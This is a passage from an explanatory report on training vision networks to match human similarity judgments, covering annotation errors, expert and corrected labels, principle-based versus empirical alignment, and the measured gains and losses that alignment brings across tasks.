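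In the example, a separate model for each group would match every choice if the groups were color, shape and use sorters, but would do no better than a single model if the groups were countries with the same mix of sorters. Group models are worth building only when much of the variance lies between the groups. This seems true of the Coffer figure, but not of trustworthiness, where regional averages are similar and most of the variance is between individuals. Each model also has less data to learn from, and someone has to decide which group a user belongs to. Even for a model of "Namibian perception", the builder would have to choose between the town and the villages.

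A model for each person avoids this decision but needs far more data. The THINGS answers come to only about 380 per participant. A cheaper way is to learn one space for everyone and a few weights for each person, as *A View From Somewhere* did for faces. Muttenthaler and colleagues mention INDSCAL, an older method of making such maps that allows for individual differences. In the example, let the three numbers in each vector stand for color (1 for red, −1 for yellow), shape (1 for round, −1 for curved) and use (1 for food, −1 for throwing):

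$$\text{apple} = (1, 1, 1), \quad \text{boomerang} = (1, -1, -1), \quad \text{banana} = (-1, -1, 1), \quad \text{ball} = (-1, 1, -1)$$

With equal weights, every pair has a dot product of −1, which is the pooled result. With a weight of 1 for color and 0 for the rest, the apple and boomerang have a similarity of 1, as do the banana and ball, while all other pairs have −1. So the same space can reproduce the answers of all three groups. But new users must answer some questions before the network can estimate their weights, and the system has to store information about how each user judges things. It will also copy a person's biases more closely than a pooled model would.

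Finally, a network could report the disagreement, for example that a third of people would pair these objects by color, a third by shape and a third by use. This preserves the difference between three consistent groups and a crowd of undecided people, which is lost when the probabilities are pooled. Researchers would have to keep each annotator's answers separate and ask some questions twice. Whoever uses the network would also still have a decision to make, since a robot putting away the apple has to choose one shelf. If its designers know the robot will work in a kitchen, they could ask annotators which objects belong together in a kitchen. Many of the people who sorted by color or shape would then probably put the apple with the banana.

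## Corrected, expert and idealized judgments as targets

Asking people which objects belong together in a kitchen gives a network more useful training data without correcting anyone's answers. Researchers can also change the target more drastically by having experts make the judgments, replacing judgments with measurements, subtracting a known bias, or estimating what people would say if they were better informed. Each change removes some errors, but someone first has to decide what counts as an error.

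### Better questions and more careful annotators

The original ImageNet annotators saw a photograph with one proposed label and only had to say whether it fit. For 10,000 of the images, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) had annotators label each distinct object by choosing from a short list drawn from the 1,000 categories. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for the validation set, which researchers use for testing. Recent classifiers had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones, so some of their apparent progress may have come from learning the quirks of the original labeling.

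Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven annotators they had trained. The annotators worked on related categories together, agreed on definitions, consulted reference photographs of species and saw suggestions from vision models. The researchers found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This figure appears to include the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet category. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

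The new labels also provide a rough test of copying. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose model, SigLIP2 learned from captioned images, and EVA-02 was trained on ImageNet's own labels. The last two columns cover images with a single valid label.

| Model | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels | Where old and new labels agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 80.92% | 46.11% |
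| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 93.55% | 42.96% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 96.91% | 35.58% |

EVA-02 performs best of the three models on images whose original labels were right, but worst on the mislabeled ones. If the mislabeled images were merely harder, EVA-02 should still have come first. We would expect this reversal if EVA-02 had learned some of the labelers' mistakes. But the annotators may also have favored the suggestions they saw. In a later round, those suggestions came from general-purpose models, so this bias would help GPT-5.4.

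Better conditions mostly fix carelessness and vague questions. They take time and money, and they don't remove the errors people make even when paying careful attention. Lupyan's participants called 798 an odd number when they were under no time pressure, and the annotators for *A View From Somewhere* responded to facial expressions after being told to ignore them. Careful procedures can also turn noise into shared bias. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in how their table defines a category affects every image in that category. All their annotators also had a European background, which may have influenced how they labeled things like the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world.

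### Experts

Some categories require knowledge that most people lack. Volkov and colleagues cite a finding that, for fine distinctions, one expert's label beats the average of ten crowd labels. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* reports that expert labels have a similar advantage in training networks to outline regions in images. Adding a second medical annotator to the first raised one network's score by 9.2%, while adding three non-medical annotators instead raised it by 5.8%.

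Experts miss things too. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three retina specialists grade 1,958 photographs for diabetic eye disease. The specialists first worked alone, then discussed every image on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74.4 and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote caught 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only in discussion. The specialists rarely raised false alarms, so they mostly erred by missing disease, and voting corrected only some of these errors.

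Through the discussions, the specialists learned to recognize dust spots and lens artifacts that looked like tiny lesions, and they agreed on more precise boundaries between grades. Using their consensus as the standard also made progress easier to see. When Krause and colleagues gave their network sharper images, its detection of mild disease seemed to improve by only about 1% when measured against the majority vote. Measured against the consensus, the chance that the network scored a diseased image above a healthy one rose from 95.2% to 98.4%.

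Crowds can match experts if they learn from them. In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) had users of a phone app look for B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. They compared the users' answers with the majority vote of six experts on 198 clips. The crowd agreed with that vote 87.9% of the time and the average expert 85.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison slightly favored the experts, since each expert's own vote counted toward the majority. When that expert's vote was left out, agreement was 87.4% for the crowd and 80.8% for the experts.

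Users trained on clips that the experts had labeled, and the researchers counted answers only from users who had recently agreed with the known labels at least 80% of the time. The crowd therefore learned to reproduce the experts' majority view, including any mistakes most of them shared, so this result does not show that the crowd was better at detecting disease. Some of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which runs the app. In *The Accuracy and Reliability of Crowdsource Annotations of Digital Retinal Images*, crowd workers with at most brief training caught 87% of the abnormal photographs but also flagged 29% of the normal ones.

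Experts also have ordinary human biases. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed radiologists blurry shapes on mammograms and asked them to reproduce each shape from memory. On average, their answers shifted 13% of the way toward the previous shape. Students showed a similar bias and were about equally accurate overall. The shapes only simulated lesions, so the experiment doesn't show how many diagnoses this bias affects. Manassi and colleagues think the bias normally helps people see a stable world, because things rarely change from one moment to the next, but consecutive X-rays show different patients. If all annotators see images in the same order, they will share the resulting errors. Using a different random order for each annotator would let many of the errors cancel out.

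Medical training may weaken some illusions. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 radiologists and radiographers with 107 students on pairs of figures that really differed in size. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, the experts picked the larger circle 49% of the time and the students 29%. Guessing would give 50%, so the surrounding circles still misled the experts on many trials. The experts also did better on the Ponzo illusion (61% compared with 52%), but on the Müller-Lyer illusion they did better only when the lines differed greatly in length. They had no advantage in judging two tabletops drawn in perspective. Neither years of experience nor the number of images viewed per day predicted an expert's resistance, so people who resist illusions may be more likely to choose this work.

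### Measurements and rules

A measurement can remove human error from the target. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph labeled as a Saharan horned viper that seemed to show a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost the same to most people. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, which settled the question more reliably than another vote would have.

Rules can serve the same purpose, as in the board game Go, where they determine who has won. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had learned from them. The paper also mentions DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained using rule-based rewards for reasoning.

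No instrument or rule can replace human odd-one-out judgments. Even where one can replace human judgments, designers still have to choose what to measure. In the checker-shadow illusion, for example, they could measure the gray on the page or the paint on the board it depicts.

### Subtracting a known bias

If researchers know how people's judgments go wrong, they can keep the judgments and correct them. In *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) did this with photographs of white blood cells. Participants estimated the probability that each picture showed a blast cell, which can indicate leukemia. They were badly overconfident. When online workers gave a probability of 100%, only 68% of the cells were blasts, and when they gave a probability near zero, 28% were.

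The researchers had correct labels for a small calibration set and used each person's answers on it to fit a correction:

$$\ln\frac{f(p)}{1-f(p)} = \alpha \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \beta$$

Here *p* is the person's estimate and *f*(*p*) is the corrected one. An α below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling estimates toward 50%, and β corrects a tendency to favor one answer. With α = 0.5 and β = 0, an estimate of 80% becomes 67%. If the person also says "blast" too readily, a β of −1 with the same α turns the original 80% into 42%.

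Suppose three people judge a cell that is not a blast, and they estimate the probability that it is one at 95%, 30% and 35%. The average is 53%, so the crowd's label is "blast". If the first person's answers on the calibration set were barely better than guesses, their α might be 0.1, which turns 95% into 57%. The average falls to 41% and the label becomes correct. Corrections like this explain why the crowd's labels became more accurate in the experiments while individual accuracy hardly changed.

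| Group | Cells | Crowd accuracy before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | All | 81.6% | 85.1% |
| Online workers | Blasts | 80.1% | 94.5% |
| Online workers | Other cells | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Users of a medical labeling app | All | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| Users of a medical labeling app | Blasts | 100% | 99.3% |
| Users of a medical labeling app | Other cells | 76.7% | 94.0% |

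Networks trained on the corrected labels improved too, from 86.0 to 86.9% on new images with the online workers' labels and from 89.2 to 96.0% with the app users' labels. About six calibration answers per online worker provided most of the benefit. But in the first experiment, correcting each worker's bias introduced a new bias into the group's labels. The original labels were about equally accurate for both kinds of cell, whereas the corrected ones included too many blasts.

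These numbers also make the method look more widely applicable than it is. Its input is only a person's estimate, not the picture, so it cannot correct an error that depends on what the picture shows. The researchers also used only images on which three specialists had independently agreed, which leaves out the cells that experts are most likely to disagree about. One of the researchers works for Centaur Labs, whose app this study used too.

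### Does a correction need the answer in advance?

All these methods face the same objection. Correcting a judgment requires a standard that shows it is wrong. If we have that standard for every case, we can train the network on it and don't need the judgments. If the standard is itself a human judgment, such as an expert's, it may also be biased, and correcting it requires another standard, which may have the same problem.

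One reply is that a standard may be available for only a sample of the data. Krause and colleagues trained their network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used 3,737 images with consensus grades to choose its settings, such as image resolution. Epping and colleagues needed correct labels only for the calibration set. Even the method that gives biased preferences less weight in reward learning relied on a few labeled examples of each bias.

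The sample has to resemble the rest in whatever causes the error. Suppose we measure 100 lines with arrowheads and find that people overestimate their length by 2 cm on average. Subtracting 2 cm from their judgments of other lines with similar arrowheads will remove most of the bias. Subtracting it from their judgments of plain lines would turn a correct 10 cm into 8 cm. We could discover this by measuring a few plain lines, but only if we thought to include them.

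The second reply is that people can recognize an error while they continue to make it. Anyone who measures the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure with a ruler will find that they are equal, but the lines will still look unequal. Reading a ruler also takes eyesight, but judging whether the end of a line touches a mark is easier than comparing two lines across a page. Covering the arrowheads or folding the paper so that the lines overlap gives the same answer. These methods have different weaknesses, so they are unlikely to all be wrong by the same amount. The standard for correcting a human judgment can therefore come from other human judgments that are more reliable or that fail in different ways.

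People also revise the standard as they apply it. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked, and the researchers changed the rule to objects that stand out at first sight. Other questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, led them to add new attributes. In an earlier study by the same group, annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with them, and in about half of the cases they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own. Each round of corrections can remove errors, though the process may never end. The researchers conclude that nobody can finish labeling a collection of this size in one pass.

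These replies work best where people have several independent ways to check an answer. Someone who distrusts a stranger's face can later find out how the stranger behaves, but people have no comparable way to check whether a boomerang is more like an apple or a banana.

### Principles instead of observed behavior

Rodemann and colleagues argue that the trouble lies in using people's behavior as the target at all. They describe alignment as adjusting a model's parameters θ to reduce a distance,

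$$\min_\theta \lVert f(\theta) - g(\omega) \rVert$$

where ω is the target and the functions *f* and *g* make the model and the target comparable. In empirical alignment, ω is observed human behavior. In prescriptive alignment, it follows from principles that people have stated in advance. Rodemann and colleagues object mainly to empirical alignment before a model goes into use, which would include AligNet.

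Rodemann and colleagues make a mostly statistical case. The people who provide judgments are rarely a representative sample, and their answers may not measure what the researchers care about. More data do not fix either problem. People also react to the systems that learn from them, so a language model's answers can change the preferences that later models are trained on. Once a model has learned a bias, the bias is hard to separate from everything else the model has learned. Rodemann and colleagues add that matching people may keep a system from discovering things that people have never noticed or cared about.

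They prefer principles because people are better at stating rules for rational choice than at following them. Most people agree that preferences should be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* should also prefer *x* to *z*. Yet studies find that people often violate this rule, especially when there are many options. One remedy is to apply the rule while collecting preferences. Once someone has chosen *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, the program records that they prefer *x* to *z* without asking them.

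This guarantees consistency, but the result can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the person would have chosen *z* over *x* if asked. A program that starts with *x* against *y* and *y* against *z* will rank *x* first. One that starts with *y* against *z* and *z* against *x* will rank *y* first. Transitivity implies that at least one of the three choices is a mistake, but not which one.

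Rodemann and colleagues also compared two methods, DoubleExp and contrastive search, for choosing each next word from the probabilities of GPT-2 XL, an old language model. DoubleExp scored higher, 87.16 to 82.82, on an empirical measure of how closely the output resembles human writing. Contrastive search scored higher, 89.68 to 82.22, on a prescriptive measure that rewards text for being coherent and not repetitive. Human evaluators also preferred contrastive search, in line with the prescriptive measure. Counting ties as half, 66% found it more coherent and 59% found it more fluent, although most saw no difference in fluency.

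The experiment shows that imitating what people write may not produce what they like to read. It is less convincing as an argument against learning from observed judgments, because it used the evaluators' observed judgments to decide which measure was right. The coherence score also came from another language model, which had learned from text.

The same difficulty affects the principles. Rodemann and colleagues defend axioms such as transitivity by saying that they meet "broad social consensus", which is a fact about what people think. They count written constitutions for language models and collections of moral rules as prescriptive, but people wrote those too, and a biased group could write biased rules. Still, a principle has advantages over thousands of separate choices. People can take their time writing it, and because it is written down, unlike a bias spread across a network's weights,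 anyone can read it, look for cases where it gives a bad result and argue for changing it.

Principles are most useful when people agree on them and the principles are enough to answer the question, as in logic. Transitivity does not determine whether a starfish is more like a fox or a cat. Rodemann and colleagues accept that empirical alignment can improve performance, for example by making a smaller model more useful, but recommend avoiding it unless strictly necessary.

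### What people would say on reflection

When people's principles conflict with their choices, we need a reason to trust one over the other. Many philosophers have looked for it in what people would think under better conditions. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) analyzes moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the nonmoral facts, imagines them vividly, has no personal stake, stays calm and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt similarly calls a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the relevant facts.

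Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A system that learned from his choices would bring him milk. On Railton's account, though, what is good for Lonnie is what a fully informed version of him would want the actual Lonnie to want, in this case clear fluids.

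The same test applies to the judgments in this report. Someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines would say that each is 10 cm long. Someone who rated a face as untrustworthy might withdraw the rating after learning that a network generated the picture and that no such person exists. A participant who paired the dog with the bone might choose the wolf after learning that the network has to recognize animals. In each case the target is still a human judgment, but one without mistakes caused by ignorance or haste.

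Nobody can collect the judgments of a fully informed person. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel doubts that one person could take in all the relevant experiences, since having some of them changes what the others are like. Two ideal observers might disagree, because people with different temperaments or upbringings could react differently to the same facts. Someone still has to decide which conditions count as ideal, which brings back the problem of choosing a standard.

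Researchers can collect a modest version of such judgments. They could record people's first answers, give them measurements or relevant facts, let them discuss their disagreements, and train the network on the revised answers. The retina specialists did something similar when they debated their grades. Their consensus could still contain mistakes that all three shared, and the study had no independent measurement of the disease to reveal them. For swelling at the center of the retina, Krause and colleagues mention a scan that shows the retina's layers in cross section as a possible check.

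## Humans as the standard for correct generalization

A scan can show that three retina specialists were wrong about swelling in an eye, but no instrument could show that English speakers are wrong about what counts as a chair. Human judgment is the right standard for some questions and a fallible guide to others. The argument for aligning networks with people tends to treat both kinds of question alike. It has four premises:

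1. The training data fit many rules, which give different answers on new cases.
2. The intended rule is the one that people would extend to new cases.
3. People extend it as they do because of how they represent things.
4. A network that matches those representations will extend the rule in the same way.

If all four premises hold, a human-aligned network will generalize as its designers intended. The example of cows and camels is enough to establish the first premise. The second needs the most care because it treats human judgments as correct by definition.

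### People as arbiters and as evidence

People are the arbiters of a question if their considered judgment makes an answer correct. For example, a stool with a low back is a chair if competent speakers who knew all about it would call it one. Their judgments are only evidence if the answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. One test is whether everyone could be wrong even after careful thought, as they could be about the length of a line, the presence of a disease or a stranger's honesty.

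When people are the arbiters, the right answer is the one they would settle on, so their considered judgments have no shared bias and averaging enough of them gives that answer. Shared bias can be any size when their judgments are only evidence of the right answer. Quick answers are only evidence in either case. For example, Lupyan's participants called 798 odd, but they knew the rule for odd numbers and would presumably have accepted the correction.

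Most tasks involve both roles, because people decide what the question is and something else may decide the answer.

| Case | What people settle | What settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A cow on a beach | The label refers to the animal and not the ground | Which animal it is, which people can nearly always see |
| The Müller-Lyer figure | The designer wants the length on the page, not the apparent length | A ruler |
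| A scan with a texture that doctors can't see | The network should detect the disease, not predict diagnoses | A biopsy or the later course of the disease |
| A trustworthy-looking face | Whether the question is about the impression or the person | Ratings for the impression, conduct for the person |

The second premise holds for the cow. For the line, people have the right concept of length but apply it inaccurately, so a network should share their concept but not their estimates. The face is similar, except that a photograph may contain almost no evidence about honesty. In that case, the best answer to the question about the person is that the photograph doesn't show whether they are honest.

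The scan is the hardest case because alignment could destroy useful information. Suppose a network represents each scan by two numbers, one for visible lesions and one for texture, and both help to predict the disease. Doctors' similarity judgments depend only on the lesions, so a map fitted to those judgments might shrink the texture number to a tenth of its size. A classifier trained on the map's output would then need a weight ten times as large to make the same use of the texture, and the usual penalty on that squared weight would be a hundred times as high. With few labeled scans, the classifier would mostly ignore the texture. If the map shrank the texture number to zero, the classifier could not recover it, however many labeled scans it had.

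### Predictive features that people cannot see

Networks do use features of this kind. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as a function *f* that assigns a number to each image *x*. With two categories, labeled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the most damaging small change δ to every image:

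$$E\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

If a feature has an average of 0.3 and the attacker can always shift it by 0.5 in the wrong direction, the average falls to −0.2, so the feature is useful but not robust.

To show that such features predict categories, the researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 photographs so that a classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen category, then labeled the photograph with that category. To a person, the photographs looked randomly labeled. Yet a new network trained only on them correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the new category always depended on the true one, so every dog might be labeled a horse, and a network that relied on what people can see would learn the wrong answers. The new network still got 43.7% right. The small changes must therefore have contained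 information that also helps classify unaltered photographs. On this view, the classifier's sensitivity to such changes looks like an error only because people can't see what it responds to.

Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that this doesn't cover every case. He made small changes to images that fooled a classifier, but a new network trained on the changed images learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs.

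The philosopher Cameron Buckner raises a different doubt in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020). He accepts that networks may detect predictive features that people find inscrutable, but asks whether these features belong to the world or are artifacts of how the networks process images. Lens flare is a comparable artifact of cameras. It can help predict where the sun was, but it isn't part of the landscape. Buckner argues that we need a theory of such artifacts to decide which features to trust. He doesn't conclude that we should discard every feature we can't see, since science has often relied on patterns that only instruments reveal.

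Whether human perception should be the standard depends partly on the task. If a designer wants a network to name photographs as people do, a picture that looks exactly like a dog should count as a dog. A feature that an invisible change can reverse is wrong by that standard, however well it predicts. If a network instead detects disease in medical scans using a texture that people can't see, their inability to see it is no objection. But the texture might come from a scanner at the hospital that treats the sickest patients, in which case it would predict disease only there. Testing the network on scans from other hospitals and machines would reveal this problem, which asking doctors whether they can see the texture would not.

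### From matching representations to matching generalizations

The third premise, that people's representations explain how they generalize, is only partly true. People also use explicit rules, instructions and context. Someone who checks the last digit of 798 can tell that it is an even number, even if it feels like an odd one. A network that copies only the similarities would tend to make the same error but lack the rule that corrects it.

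The fourth premise depends on what "matches" means. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that an alignment measure can make two systems look alike when they differ in important ways. A flexible measure may fit hundreds of parameters before comparing the systems, and an average over many images may hide the ones on which they disagree.

Adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to withstand small malicious changes to its input, can make some of its responses more like people's. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four classifiers trained this way also draw the boundaries between categories where people do. They had an image generator search for pictures that one classifier confidently labeled, for example, a lion and another labeled a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between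 the two categories, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

Other people's majority answer predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.6 to 51.3% for the classifiers' answers. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagree, so any choice matches exactly one of them and the four classifiers' scores have to average about 50%. Only the differences between those scores are informative, and no classifier did clearly better than its rivals. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These results show that networks can resemble people in one respect and still differ greatly from them on pictures chosen to reveal differences. They don't show how a human-aligned model would do, because none of these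 networks had learned from human similarity judgments.

### The U-shaped relation

Whether alignment helps in practice is a separate question from whether the argument for it is sound. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, approached it by treating learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the dog than to the car", and a student uses them to place the object in its own space. Let ε be the probability that the student's space disagrees with the teacher's about a comparison. The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

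$$\frac{d \log n}{1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)}$$

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of objects both already know. The denominator is the amount of information, in bits, that each comparison conveys. It is 1 when the two spaces agree completely. At ε = 0.1 it is 0.53, so the student needs 1.9 times as many comparisons, and at ε = 0.3 it needs 8.4 times as many. At ε = 0.5 the comparisons convey nothing. Beyond that point learning gets easier again, because a student that disagrees nine times out of ten can reverse every answer and be right nine times out of ten. Performance should therefore be U-shaped, with the worst results in the middle.

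The researchers tested this on 491 vision networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. Networks with high or low alignment learned new categories from a few examples better than those in the middle. A network's distance from the average alignment accounted for about 20% of the variation in learning from one example. The same pattern appeared on harder pictures of familiar categories. The table gives average accuracy on those pictures.

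| Test pictures | Five most aligned networks | Five closest to average | Five least aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool classifiers | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These results are correlations. The researchers adjusted for each network's accuracy on ImageNet, but the networks also differed in design and training. All the networks in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned well from few examples, so other features of that family may partly explain the left side of the U. The test also differs from the theory, which puts the low point at 50% agreement with people. The researchers measured distance from the average network, which may agree with people more often than that.

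Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The relation between alignment and these benefits was weaker for pictures of clothing and weakest for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment. They also limit the claim to tasks that people set and can solve. They say the goal for problems such as protein folding should be alignment with physical laws instead.

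### Gains and losses by task

An experiment that changes a network's alignment gives better evidence than a comparison of existing networks. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several vision networks in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* They used NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images. Each triplet has a reference image and two variations, and people chose which variation looked more like the reference. The dataset keeps only triplets on which all raters agreed. The three images show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in features such as pose, layout, color and number of objects.

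After fine-tuning, the networks outlined regions better in 16 of 20 comparisons, estimated depth better in 27 of 36 and counted better in 35 of 36, but they were worse at recognizing ordinary photographs in 35 of 42. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, averaged over six networks, one of which combines three of the others.

| Task | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a simple shape | 65.8% | 84.0% |
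| Reading house numbers | 67.8% | 71.6% |
| Recognizing pet breeds | 92.4% | 88.7% |
| Recognizing types of scene | 80.8% | 76.6% |
| Finding tumor tissue | 85.0% | 84.0% |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 77.6% | 77.2% |

Sundaram and colleagues suggest that recognition of pet breeds gets worse because animals that look alike to people may belong to different breeds. AligNet improved the recognition of pet breeds from one example, but it used different human judgments and a different training method. The choice of judgments matters, since fine-tuning on the same number of triplets from THINGS, which AligNet's teacher learned from, made counting and the retrieval of matching clothes worse. The amount of training matters too. Retrieval of matching clothes improved over roughly the first thousand training steps on NIGHTS and then declined, though it stayed above its starting level.

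We can't learn much about the invisible texture from the small losses on medical images. Both tasks come from a benchmark that *A Large-scale Study of Representation Learning with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark* (2019) restricted to tasks people can solve by sight. To test for lost features, we would need a task that networks can do but people can't.

The counting results suggest that alignment may have made the number of objects more prominent without adding information about it. When the researchers estimated the count in a simple scene from the most similar pictures, alignment reduced the average error from 1.11 to 0.89 objects. But when they trained a linear classifier to name the count, alignment lowered accuracy for five of the six networks. The first method depends directly on the distances between pictures, while a classifier can use a direction that has little influence on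 those distances. This explanation is tentative because the two tests also score errors differently, since classifier accuracy treats being off by one the same as being off by five.

Training a network to name objects well can also make it less aligned with people. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training and stronger regularization lowered agreement with people's perception of distorted images, though all three usually improve classification.

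Researchers also hope that alignment will make networks more secure, because people don't notice most adversarial changes. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025) compared 118 networks on the 106 benchmarks of Brain-Score and then attacked them with changes of at most 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel. Average similarity to brain recordings accounted for at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average similarity to human behavior accounted for about 7% under the weakest attack and had no statistically significant relation to accuracy under the stronger ones. Some individual benchmarks predicted much more, especially those that test whether a network recognizes objects by shape or by texture. These are correlations too, and with 106 benchmarks some will be strong by chance, although several of the best predictors measured much the same thing.

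### Learning what people value

People decide what they themselves value, so alignment should help most with learning their values. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot that steals candy and gets a penalty. Its owner wants it to avoid similar wrongs without first trying each one. Suppose the penalty is 20 points and the robot predicts the penalty for a new action by multiplying 20 by the similarity between the two actions. If it rates stealing a bicycle as 0.9 similar to stealing candy, it predicts a penalty of 18. If it instead judges similarity by the length of the actions' descriptions and rates the pair 0.1, it predicts a penalty of only 2 and may steal the bicycle.

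The researchers first ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they damaged an agent's similarities by varying amounts. Alignment correlated with the average reward (0.65 to 0.75) and with the number of immoral actions (−0.70 to −0.80). Below a certain level of alignment, an agent did worse than one that ignored similarity. Alignment was bound to help somewhat, because the undamaged similarities came directly from the moral scores that the agent had to learn.

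The next experiment used people's ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions. An agent learned from feedback on 25 of them and then chose among the other 25, using one of several language models to measure how similar the descriptions were. Agents whose similarities were closer to people's earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions, both while learning and on the new actions. This held for most of ten values, including fairness and honesty. The exception was difficulty, where alignment did not significantly help with new actions, perhaps because how difficult an action is depends on who is acting.

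Comparing language models this way gives only correlations, but Wynn and colleagues also moved each model's similarities step by step toward people's, and performance improved. This is stronger evidence that the similarities themselves matter. But this test required human similarity judgments of the same actions the agent would later face, which a robot in a new situation wouldn't have. Among nine large language models that chose actions directly, the correlation with reward was only 0.1, because nearly all of them avoided immoral actions anyway.

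In a control experiment where the reward was the number of characters in a description, human similarity judgments were no longer the best ones to use. People's sense of which actions are alike is informative about their values but has little to do with text length.

### Aligning selectively

These results support copying how people divide up the world, but not their estimates or impressions. A designer could use human similarity judgments for the cow, ruler measurements for the line, and later diagnoses for the scan. For the face, the designer would leave out ratings of character or label them as impressions.

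The gains in counting and locating shapes fit this division. NIGHTS records which pictures look alike to people, not their estimates of number or position. Training on these judgments apparently made number and position more prominent in the networks' representations, while the correct answers came from each task's labels. So human judgments of appearance can improve a network's measurements without passing on people's errors of measurement.

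Keeping impressions out is harder because similarity judgments don't include reasons. Someone may pair two faces because both look honest, even if nobody mentions honesty. A designer could check for this by testing whether rated trustworthiness is more prominent in the aligned network than in a control network trained without the human answers.

It is also hard to know which details to preserve. AligNet penalizes large departures from the original representation, and *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) describes an earlier method, gLocal, that rearranges a representation space on a large scale while keeping each image's neighbors. Such constraints protect details that people's answers don't cover, including misleading ones, like the grass under the cow, as well as useful ones, like the texture in the scan. Similarity judgments can't be used to tell them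 apart, because people's answers depend on neither.

Changing one feature at a time could show whether people ignore a feature because they judge it irrelevant or because they can't perceive it. If people notice that the grass under a cow has been changed to sand and still say "cow", they have judged the ground irrelevant, and a network can safely learn to disregard it. But if doctors can't tell a scan with a certain texture from one without it, their unchanged diagnosis isn't evidence that the texture is irrelevant, and the designer should keep that feature until data on the disease show whether it matters.
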